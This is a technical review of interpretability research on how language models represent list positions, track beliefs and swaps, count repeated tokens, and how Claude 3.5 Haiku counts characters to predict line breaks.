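The activations for different places in a list are harder to tell apart in the middle than at the ends. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a linear probe could easily identify the first and last groups, but that the middle groups overlapped, more so in longer lists. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that, in Gemma 2 2B, retrieval by place works well at the ends of a list and much worse in the middle.

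Zhou measured the spacing directly. In lists of up to eight facts, the distance between neighbouring places shrinks further down the list. Suppose two places are $d$ apart and the activation has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The noise carries it past the halfway point to the neighbour with probability

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the upper tail of the normal distribution. That is 2.3% for $d = 4\sigma$ but 16% for $d = 2\sigma$. Within each model, the distance to the nearest neighbour accounted for 82% of the variation in how reliably an added change reached a given fact. The first fact was the easiest to reach, and success fell towards the middle and usually rose slightly at the last fact. The last fact has a neighbour on only one side, which may help.

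Models vary greatly in how long a list can get before their recall fails. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave 30 open models with up to 12 billion parameters lists of names, each with an assigned task, and asked for one person's task. They recorded the list length at which each model's accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy on a single pair. This length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most they could test, excluding one model that couldn't reliably recall even one pair. The median was 3 for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for models with newer methods.

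Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Pythia models handled between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 models handled 3 at half a billion parameters, 24 at 3 billion and 16 at 7 billion. None of these models is close to the frontier, so we can infer little from these results about how many pairs current leading models can handle.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether models fail because the names' activations overlap. In seven models, an item's place in the list predicted errors, and adding the overlap barely improved the prediction. Errors were rarest at the start of the list and did not become less frequent again at the end. This differs from the pattern Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, possibly because 256 tokens of filler separated the list from the question.

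Training can change which method a model relies on. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compares models trained only on text with models also trained on images. The text-only models retrieved items mainly by place, while the others retrieved them mainly by content. Retrieval by content should work better for lists longer than those in training because it doesn't depend on locating the seventh or the twentieth item.

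### Who believes what

A model can also use order codes to keep track of what characters in a story know. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked the model what one character believes a container holds. If neither character can see the other, each knows only about their own container. The team studied Llama 3 70B in most detail and repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B.

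Their explanation is based on an operation they call a lookback. The model copies one label to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token acts as an address for nearby information that may be useful later, and the copy at the later token acts as a pointer to that address. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and copies the information to the later token. Answering a question takes two lookbacks. The first uses the order codes of the character and the container to find the drink's order code, and the second uses that code to find the drink.

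In one story, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. In a second story, Carla goes first and pours tea. The question is about Carla's drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the second story into the first. Between layers 34 and 52, this changed the answer from coffee to beer, which Carla pours in neither story. The activation at those layers carried "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. After layer 56, copying changed the answer to tea, so by then the activation held the drink itself.

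When the story says that one character can see the other, a third lookback brings in what the observed character did. Copying only the activations of the sentence about who sees whom worked up to layer 23, and copying only those of the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those layers, both had to be copied, as expected if the address is in one place and the pointer in the other. Exactly what information this lookback retrieves could not be determined with only two characters. Two characters are also an easy test of order codes, because a list of two has no middle positions that could be hard to tell apart.

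### When the order changes

Everything so far assumes that Ben keeps his plate. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems by how the text can update the facts. The easiest only add facts that never change. Next come updates that state the new value outright, as in "Ben now has the jug". Swaps are harder because the result depends on what each person had before. Here are four swaps in the running example:

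| Step | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | cup | plate | bowl |
| Ann and Ben swap | plate | cup | bowl |
| Ben and Cal swap | plate | bowl | cup |
| Ann and Ben swap | bowl | plate | cup |
| Ben and Cal swap | bowl | cup | plate |

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found no sign that models they trained on the problem work through the table row by row, one step per layer. A model that did this would run out of layers on long sequences. They mostly trained Pythia 160M, using a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, to give the arrangement after every step. Each model learned one of two algorithms.

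The associative algorithm combines steps before applying them. In the example, one layer merges the first two swaps into a single rule, by which Ann gets Ben's object, Ben gets Cal's and Cal gets Ann's. At the fourth swap's token, the same layer merges the last two swaps, which here give the same rule. The next layer combines the two rules, so Ann ends up with Cal's original object, Ben with Ann's and Cal with Ben's. This matches the last row of the table. If $a_t$ is the rearrangement at step $t$, the activation after $\ell$ of these layers holds

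$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1}\cdots a_t ,$$

which covers twice as many steps as the layer before. Seven layers are enough for 100 steps.

The parity-associative algorithm first narrows down the possible arrangements using parity, which is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The six possible arrangements of three objects split into two groups of three, and every swap moves from one group to the other. After four swaps, the arrangement must be in the same group as the start, so it must be cup-plate-bowl, plate-bowl-cup or bowl-cup-plate. The model computes parity in its early layers, then uses a procedure like the associative one to choose among the three. In the experiments, a single step could be any rearrangement, so the model couldn't get the parity from the number of steps. Some early attention heads attended specifically to rearrangements equivalent to an odd number of swaps.

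To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer, from the start of the text up to some token. In associative models, the stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the number of steps combined. In the other models, restoring a shorter stretch often left answers with the wrong parity. A probe could also read parity from the early layers of these other models, but in associative models only from the last layer or not at all. Each algorithm must produce its own patterns, but finding them doesn't prove that a model follows that algorithm exactly.

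Sometimes models learned different algorithms only because their training data came in a different order. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity shortcut. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those without pretraining tended to learn the shortcut. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the shortcut. Both types of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length and then got much worse, though the associative models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did.

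Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either algorithm for situations described in ordinary language. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found a less precise process in Gemma models. When the models read that someone had removed an object from a box, the scores of objects in other boxes also fell. This suggests that the models undo the pairing of object and box partly by position, with the same imprecision as in retrieval. Putting two worked examples in the prompt greatly reduced or removed this effect of position, so a model may handle the same list differently depending on what comes before it.

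## What attention can count in principle

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same for a thousand copies as for ten, as in the NoPE model that reads one repeated token. This can make counting difficult for attention, even though counting looks simpler than following swaps because each new item only adds one.

Repeating a whole text doesn't change the average either. Let $m_i$ be the exponential of token $i$'s attention score. As Yu and Ha (2026) show in *What Softmax Throws Away*, repeating the input $r$ times gives

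$$\frac{r\sum_i m_i v_i}{r\sum_i m_i} = \frac{\sum_i m_i v_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

so $r$ cancels. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that without a position signal or a causal mask, this happens in every layer, so the strings "10" and "1100" produce the same vectors. Such a model can tell that half the digits are ones, but not how many ones there are.

Yu and Ha propose dividing by $(\sum_i m_i^p)^{1/p}$ instead, with $p$ slightly above 1. Repeating the input $r$ times then multiplies the length of the output vector by $r^{1-1/p}$. With $p = 1.1$, doubling the input this way makes the vector 6.5% longer. They tested this mainly on models that predict links in changing networks. In one other setting they tested, a later rescaling step could erase the extra length.

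### A count as a ratio

Ordinary attention can count if one token serves as a fixed reference. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) use this trick in *Thinking Like Transformers*, which introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Suppose a head attends equally to the start token and to each of the $w$ tokens it should count, and only the start token has a value of 1 along some direction. The head's output along that direction is

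$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{x} - 1 ,$$

and the MLP can do the second step. *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, counts this way. A model can get absolute position from the causal mask in the same way, except that the head then attends to every token so far.

As with position, neighbouring ratios get closer together as the count grows, so rounding eventually erases the difference. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (2019) explains that bfloat16 keeps 8 significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. The outputs for 9 and 10 items, 1/10 and 1/11, are about 19 rounding steps apart, but those for 999 and 1,000 items round to the same number. The first neighbouring outputs to do so are 1/190 and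 1/191, for 189 and 190 items.

A bfloat16 model need not lose count at 190, however. The standard attention routine tested in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) takes bfloat16 inputs but adds them up in 32-bit precision, so a head can compute a finer value than it can pass on. A different ratio between the start token's weight and an item's weight can also help. If the start token gets 1,000 times the weight of an item, and its value is $-1$ where an item's is $+1$, the output is $(w-1000)/(w+1000)$. This is close to zero for counts near 1,000, and bfloat16 numbers are much denser near zero. Other heads could cover other ranges of counts.

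Measured limits don't cluster at 190 either. Dai and Fan asked 205 models, with and without written reasoning, to count identical items. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

### When one more item makes no difference

Barbero and colleagues prove a related limit for the whole network. They compare a prompt followed by $n$ ones with the same prompt followed by $n+1$ ones. As $n$ grows, the last token's vectors in the two texts become arbitrarily close, which they call representational collapse. Once the gap is too small for the number format to represent, the model has to give the same answer to both, so at least one count is wrong.

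A head that attends evenly to all tokens can measure the share of ones in the text, but each added one changes that share less. After a 20-token prompt, 50 ones make up 71.4% of the text and 51 make up 71.8%, a difference of about one step in bfloat16. With 500 and 501 ones, the shares are 96.154% and 96.161%, which round to the same bfloat16 value.

In Gemma 7B, the last-layer vectors for sequences of $n$ and $n+1$ ones were nearly indistinguishable at machine precision once $n$ reached about 50. The vectors stayed distinct at greater lengths when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit also kept them distinct. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a much larger Google model, to count ones and add up strings of ones. Its errors grew quickly with length, and 100 was by far its most common answer, which suggests that it was estimating.

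The proof assumes that position signals fade with distance, which rotary embeddings don't guarantee. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on experiments to fill it. In simulated attention layers with random vectors, the collapse appeared with all four position schemes they tried.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar convergence in Llama 2. After 500 repetitions of a word, the first attention layer's output was close to its output for the same word with nothing before it. But collapse doesn't explain every miscount. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) examines small Llama and Qwen models that miscounted repeated words. Their attention patterns showed no sign of collapse, and probes could still read the right count.

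Counting also requires every item to have the same influence on the answer, regardless of its position. In a causal model, everything that affects the next prediction has to reach the last token's vector. At each layer, information can stay at its current position or move to a later one, so early tokens have many more routes to that vector than late ones. In a three-layer model reading five tokens, there are 15 routes from the first token and only one from the last.

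Barbero and colleagues prove that a token's influence on the final vector is at most a constant times a sum over these routes, each weighted by the attention along it. They use "over-squashing", a term from graph neural network research, for the loss of information when so much has to pass into one vector. This may be why Gemini 1.5 was better at naming the first digit of "01…1" than the last digit of "1…10". When asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits.

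The sum is only an upper limit, so a token with many routes may still have little influence. The derivation also treats attention weights as independent of the input. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out that this ignores the queries and keys, which a model could use to attend strongly to a late token.

### Vector size and vocabulary

What attention can count depends on the number of different tokens as well as the length of the text. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study how a transformer could count how many times the last token of a text occurs in it. For "a a b b a c c d a", the answer is 4.

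The simplest solution gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, at right angles to the others. A head that attends evenly to every token then outputs a histogram, here 4/9 along the direction for "a", 2/9 for "b", 2/9 for "c" and 1/9 for "d". The residual stream still holds the last token, "a", so the MLP can pick out 4/9. Multiplying this by the length of the text, 9, which a position signal can supply, gives the count of 4.

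Keeping a separate tally for each token without interference requires at least as many dimensions $d$ as there are tokens in the vocabulary, $m$. With fewer dimensions, some token vectors overlap, so occurrences of one token change another's tally. If $m \ge 2d$ and the vectors have length one, at least one pair has a dot product of magnitude $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ or more. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is about 0.011, so 1,000 copies of one token could change another's tally by about 11.

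Their alternative, CountAttend, needs only about $\log m$ dimensions. The last token attends only to the $c$ occurrences of the same token, including itself, so each gets a weight of $1/c$. A mark on the last token's value lets the MLP read that weight. But the scores of matching tokens have to grow with the length of the text, or the many non-matching tokens together draw too much attention. If the vectors are at right angles, matching tokens must score about $\ln(2n)$ higher than the others in a text of $n$ tokens, which is 7.6 for 1,000 tokens.

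The MLP then has to turn $1/c$ into $c$. About $\sqrt{n}$ neurons appear to be enough for this, or some 30 for counts up to 1,000. Yehudai and colleagues state that the width must grow in proportion to $n$, which would make CountAttend impractical for long texts. But their MLP approximates a curve with straight segments, using roughly one neuron per bend, and the segments can get longer as the count rises. Placing the bends at counts of 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on keeps the error within half a count. Precision is a harder problem than width, because near a count of 1,000 an error of 0.0000005 in $1/c$ changes the result by half a count.

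Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound for networks of any depth. Suppose $N$ copies of one token come before a final token that is either the same token or a different one with a very similar vector. The two inputs are almost identical but their correct answers are far apart, so the network has to amplify a tiny difference. The bound rules out little at realistic sizes. With 4,096 dimensions, a vocabulary of 128,000 and token vectors of length one, it rules out nothing below about 700 tokens, even for a network that doesn't amplify differences at all.

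There is a firmer result for a harder task, finding how often the most common token occurs. Suppose no token repeats within either half of a text. The answer is 2 if some token appears in both halves and 1 otherwise, so computing it at the last token requires information about the whole first half. In a one-layer transformer with embedding dimension $d$, $h$ heads and $p$ bits per number, attention can deliver only about $dhp$ bits to that token. To solve the task, $dhp$ must therefore grow at least in proportion to the smaller of the vocabulary size $m$ and the text length $n$. The argument doesn't carry over to deeper models, where earlier layers can spread the comparison over many tokens.

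Small transformers with 16 to 64 dimensions, trained to count tokens, made steadily larger errors as the vocabulary grew, until they did no better than guessing the average count. With more dimensions, layers or heads, this happened at larger vocabularies. Four pretrained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters were also tested on lists of up to 30 numbers. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 got much worse as the lists grew, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better. The lists contained at most eight different numbers, and eight vectors easily fit at right angles in thousands of dimensions, so crowding is unlikely to explain these models' errors.

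### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) examines which solutions training finds. Its one-layer models had no position signal or causal mask. They read ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 and had to output, for each token, how many times it appeared in the sequence. For a shorter sequence such as "A B D D B B", the correct output would be 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3.

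In relation-based counting, attention does most of the work by comparing tokens. One construction makes the start token's vector the sum of all the others, so that every token matches it as well as it matches its own copies. If a token occurs $k$ times among $L$ tokens, it gives the start token a weight of

$$\frac{e}{(k+1)\,e + L - k},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. For ten tokens, this is 0.188 when $k=1$ and 0.152 when $k=3$.

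A single neuron can read this weight, and the model doesn't need to invert it. The output layer gives each possible count a score that is linear in the neuron's value, with slopes and offsets chosen so that the right count always scores highest. A language model also picks its answer from a fixed set of tokens, so it could skip the inversion in CountAttend too.

In inventory-based counting, attention only mixes the tokens together, as in the histogram solution. The MLP has a neuron for each token in the alphabet, and switches off all of them except the one for the token still in the residual stream. The architecture determines how few neurons are enough, given at least 32 dimensions:

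| Attention | Start token | Method with the fewest neurons | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares tokens, with softmax | Yes | Relation-based | 1 |
| Compares tokens, without softmax | No | Relation-based | 1 |
| Compares tokens, with softmax | No | Inventory-based | 32 |
| Fixed weights, with or without softmax | No | Inventory-based | 32 |

The third row needs more neurons because softmax weights sum to one, so attention outputs a weighted average. Anything that all tokens have in common is unchanged by averaging, however many tokens there are, so it can't encode a count.

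Behrens and colleagues found that trained models largely followed this pattern. A model with a start token and only two neurons was right 99.9% of the time, and its attention to the start token tracked the count. For models without a start token, the researchers fed the MLP artificial mixtures of three tokens. The MLP's answer depended mainly on the share of whichever token was in the residual stream, as expected of an inventory. When a model had the capacity for both methods, the researchers couldn't tell which it had learned.

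Some models with fewer than 32 dimensions were still almost perfect. Counts are whole numbers, so a small overlap between vectors doesn't necessarily change the answer, and softmax can shrink the weight on tokens that match only partly. The margin for error shrinks as lists get longer, and with the same amount of training, models did worse on lists of 30. Most language models have both softmax and a start token, so they could in principle use relation-based counting. Their causal mask would make the same head produce a running count instead of the total.

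### One pass, fixed precision, fixed size

Most of these impossibility results concern a single pass through a model whose size and precision stay fixed while the text or vocabulary grows. A transformer with fixed precision can't even attend evenly to inputs of unlimited length, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes, so theorists commonly let the number of bits grow with $\log n$ for an input of length $n$. Other idealised models can do far more. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can answer any yes-or-no question built from polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the square of the number of c's.

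A proof that a model must fail on long enough texts doesn't show whether it fails at 100 items or at ten million. Even if a construction works, training may not find it.

Writing out steps changes the problem because each written token becomes input to another pass. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses low-precision transformers that write and summarise their steps to simulate Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any algorithm. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), the depth, width and precision these transformers need grow only logarithmically. Counting is easy for a Turing machine, but trained models differ from these constructions in their weights, precision and architecture. Dai and Fan conclude that no theorem predicts or rules out counting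 to any particular length, so they measured it.

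## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break lines

Emails, source code and court rulings often have line breaks at a fixed width, and a model trained on such text has to predict where the breaks fall. To do this, the model needs a running count of characters, although it receives only tokens, and it has to compute that count in a single forward pass. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this, from the lengths of individual tokens to the prediction of a line break.

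Researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within $k$ characters, for $k$ from 15 to 150 in steps of five. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

The main example has a limit of 50 characters per line. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, which leaves 8. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes 9 characters with the space before it, so the line has to break first. Haiku gave a newline a probability of 79%. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes 4 characters with the space and fits.

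The prompt never states the line limit. One earlier line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so this line alone shows only that the limit is between 49 and 52. The model has to estimate the limit from such lines, count the characters in the current line, work out how many remain, and compare that number with the length of a word it has not yet written.

To find these quantities, the researchers trained a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others. They had first tried probes and patching alone, without much success. They didn't know then that Haiku keeps the line width separate from the character count, or that it stores the width only at newline tokens.

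### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (counting from zero) predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but Haiku's representation of the count spans several dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. The curve resembles a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

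The probe missed this because it only finds a direction along which the activations rise with the count. Suppose the activation for count $c$ is $(A\cos\omega c,\ A\sin\omega c,\ c)$. A probe that reads only the third number predicts the count perfectly, however large $A$ is, but doesn't reveal the circle in the first two. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, a value of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about 5 characters. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, also had a typical error of 5 characters.

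Ten crosscoder features cover the curve, each responding to a range of character counts. The ranges get wider as the count grows. Most counts activate two neighbouring features, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, for example, the two active features respond to counts of about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65. Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature.

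*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of local tiling from a global code, in which a small group of features spans the whole space containing the curve. With tiling, the number of features might depend only on the size of the dictionary, since a larger one could cut the curve into smaller pieces. But Gurnee and colleagues found features with very similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, although some features did split by line width. Of three features for counts of roughly 20 to 45, one responded at every width, one mainly in wide text and one mainly near the end of the line.

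To test whether Haiku uses the curve, they removed its main components from one early layer. The model's loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere, and removing random directions did little harm. They then changed the count itself at the end of the aluminum prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation for count $c$, they replaced the activation $h$ by

$$\tilde h = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

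in three adjacent early layers, and made a matching change at the token before. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions that hold the curve.

### Why the curve ripples

Neighbouring counts have similar vectors. Counts further apart have negative cosine similarity, and at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and attribute it to fitting many counts into few dimensions.

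If the counts lay on a straight line, rescaling would squash them together, as it would have squashed the positions in GPT-2's table. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between these two arrangements.

To see what the best compromise looks like, place $n$ counts around a circle, which avoids the complication of the two ends. Let the ideal similarity between counts $i$ and $j$ be $f(i-j)$, where $f$ is a narrow peak, so that each count resembles its close neighbours and nothing else. In the table $X_{ij} = f(i-j)$, each row is the previous one shifted by one place, as in the co-occurrence table for months. Its principal components are therefore again sine and cosine waves:

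$$f(m) = \sum_{r} a_r \cos\frac{2\pi r m}{n} .$$

Reproducing the table exactly can take as many as $n$ dimensions. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps the components with the largest amplitudes, which for a smooth peak are the slowest waves. Five dimensions have room for a constant and two waves, since each wave needs a sine and a cosine. If the peak is very narrow, these components are about equally strong, and the vector for count $i$ is

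$$v_i = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta_i,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta_i,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta_i,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta_i\big), \qquad \theta_i = \frac{2\pi i}{n} .$$

For two counts that are an angle $\Delta$ apart, the similarity is

$$v_i\cdot v_j = \frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos2\Delta}{5} .$$

With 150 counts around the circle, this falls from 1 to 0 at a distance of 30 characters and reaches $-0.25$ at about 44. It returns to zero at 60 and rises to 0.2 at 75. The missing fast waves would have cancelled these ripples. The curve itself is wavy because its last two coordinates go around twice while the two before them go around once.

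The same construction shows how a model can shift every count by the same amount $s$ with one matrix. The matrix rotates the first wave's coordinates by $2\pi s/n$ and the second wave's by twice that angle, which moves count $i$ to count $i+s$ for every $i$. The position vectors of the 2017 transformer can be shifted in the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others. The points settled into a curve with the same ringing, but a single matrix generally cannot slide such a curve along itself. Haiku's curve is close to the version made of sine and cosine waves. These waves capture at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most possible. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because plain waves do not account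 for the features' ranges widening at higher counts.

Karkada and colleagues derived similar waves from word statistics rather than from a shortage of dimensions. Both derivations assume that similarity depends only on the difference between two values, so both explanations could be right.

### Adding up the tokens

Haiku starts its count with the length of each token, which its embeddings encode. The average embeddings for tokens of 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle, with a third component that rises and falls.

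To add up lengths, a head needs a fixed reference. The last newline serves this purpose here, like the start token in the previous section's counting constructions. In a simplified version by Gurnee and colleagues, a head gives each token since the newline a weight of $\alpha$ and gives the rest of its attention to the newline, which contributes nothing to the output. If token $t$ has $\ell_t$ characters and its value is proportional to that length, the head outputs

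$$\alpha \sum_{t} \ell_t .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and one token per word, "element with atomic" gives $0.05 \times (7+5+7) = 0.95$, which represents 19 characters. The head can attend to at most 20 tokens at this weight, so longer lines would need more heads that start later.

The real heads estimate the count more crudely. Head 1 in layer 0 attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line. During this time, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. It then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Once none of its attention falls on the newline, it favours a count of about 40, which is right for eight tokens of five characters each. It adjusts this estimate for the lengths of the tokens it attends to, moving it towards 10 to 35 for short tokens and above 40 for long ones. When its attention is divided between the newline and other tokens, its output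 blends the two estimates.

Other heads switch away from the newline at different points in the line. The output of each head in layer 0 lies almost along a single straight ray, and only the sum of these outputs forms the curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The heads in layer 1 also read the estimate from layer 0, which lets them sharpen it. Over the first few layers, the similarity between neighbouring counts becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing gets stronger, as the derivation predicts for a curve that keeps more of the fast waves. Gurnee and colleagues left MLPs out of this part of the analysis because attention heads affect the count about four times as much.

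Haiku seems to measure the line width in the same way, by counting characters from one newline to the next and storing the total at the second one. It uses some different heads for this, probably because a head that uses the previous newline as its reference has to work differently when the current token is a newline.

### How many characters remain

The vector at "called" contains the character count, 42, and the vector at an earlier newline contains the line width. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two.

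The researchers trained one set of probes for the character count and another for the line width, then compared them. In the residual stream, the direction for each count best matches the direction for the equal width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. A boundary head's query matrix transforms the count and its key matrix transforms the width. After these transformations, the similarity is almost 1, and the best match for a count $c$ is a slightly larger width, $c+\varepsilon$. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier newline when about $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whether the lines are 50 or 120 characters wide. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

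This comparison depends on the shift that the waves make possible. If Haiku stored both quantities as plain numbers along one direction, the score would be proportional to their product, so a count of 42 would match a width of 100 better than a width of 50. Adding a constant, as in the construction that gave relative positions in a NoPE model, would let a head compute the difference without a curve. But the difference changes steadily and has no peak at the distance that matters.

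One boundary head is not enough, because its output rises and then falls as the end of the line approaches. The first of the three heads that the researchers show gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Each of the three has its own offset, so their outputs change fastest at different distances:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
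| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

The output of each head lies almost on a straight line. The sum of these outputs is a curve in two dimensions with the distances spaced evenly along it, and those two dimensions account for 92% of the variance. Removing them worsens Haiku's predictions mainly where the next token is a newline. Changing the position along the curve changes the probability of a newline in the aluminum prompt. Several layers have boundary heads, usually in groups of about three.

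### Whether the next word fits

The features for an approaching boundary appear about a third of the way through the network and do not depend on the next word. At about 90% of the network's depth, Haiku also has a prediction of that word. The most influential feature in the aluminum prompt is active at this depth and responds when the expected word is too long for the line. Its two main inputs are a feature for the word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary. Other features respond when the next word only just fits, and lower the probability of a newline.

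Suppose $r$ characters remain and the next word needs $\ell$. Haiku represents the two numbers in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so in simplified form the activation contains $r\,u + \ell\,w$, with $u$ and $w$ perpendicular. Reading the activation along $u - w$ gives $r-\ell$, and the word fits if this is zero or more. With 8 characters left, the result is $8-9=-1$ for "aluminum" and $8-4=4$ for "tin". If both numbers lay along the same direction, the activation would hold only their sum, so it would be the same for a 9-character word with 8 characters left as for an 8-character word with 9 left.

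Geometrically, the rule is a plane that separates the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues found such a plane using average activations in three dimensions, then applied it to real text. It separated the places where a line should break from the others with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen break scores higher than a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors come from Haiku's prediction of the next word rather than its count.

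The plane explains only part of the decision. When several next words are plausible, an ideal model would give the newline the combined probability of the words that are too long to fit, and leave the probabilities of the shorter words unchanged. To test this, the researchers compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two differed too much to fit that rule.

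### The "@@" illusion

Some of the heads that use the last newline as their reference also respond to "@@". In git diffs, which show changes to code, this string marks the start of a block of changes. When other text follows it on the same line, it is a sensible place to restart the count.

When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines, Haiku no longer predicted the newline as it had before. One of the important attention heads normally attends from a newline to the previous newline, but here it also attended to "@@". They describe this as a visual illusion because a cue that is useful in one setting distorts a measurement in another.

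The researchers then inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few, including ">>", "}}" and "||", disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these also come from code or act as separators. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newlines generally disrupted the prediction more. This supports the explanation, but it is only a correlation across the inserted strings, and they offer the misapplied git-diff rule as only one possible interpretation.

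The illusion also appears when the prompt explicitly asks which of two texts is shorter. Haiku underestimates the length of a text containing "@@", whichever option comes first. If the part after "@@" is longer than the other text, Haiku correctly picks the other text, as expected if the count restarts at "@@".

### What the study leaves out

How Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines is unknown. It might use the longest width or a moving average that favours recent lines. The study doesn't explain how Haiku handles documents whose line width changes, next words that span several tokens, or uncertainty in its own count. It also leaves out Markdown links and footnotes, whose visible length differs from their number of characters in the source.

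The account of the early and middle steps meets the third grade of evidence described at the start, since it identifies which heads write the count and which heads read it. The evidence for the final step comes more from features and average activations. Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers can't repeat the interventions on the same model.

### Line breaking in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the study with public models. Its researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline where one belonged. They also fitted linear probes for the character count at every layer and applied principal component analysis to the average activations at the best one:

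| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe $R^2$ | Best layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 (several sizes) | 12.3–19.7% | 0.36 | 6 | 78.8% |

A larger model does not always get more newlines right. The largest GPT-2 got 19.7% right, while the much smaller Pythia 410M got 63.8%. T-Tech's researchers suspect that GPT-2 saw less text with fixed line widths in training. The GPT-2 probe results are for one model.

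Probes read the count about equally well in the two Pythia models, but the larger model predicts almost twice as many newlines. In Gemma 3 4B the best probe reached only 0.49, although all the Gemma 3 models tested predicted at least 64% of the newlines correctly.

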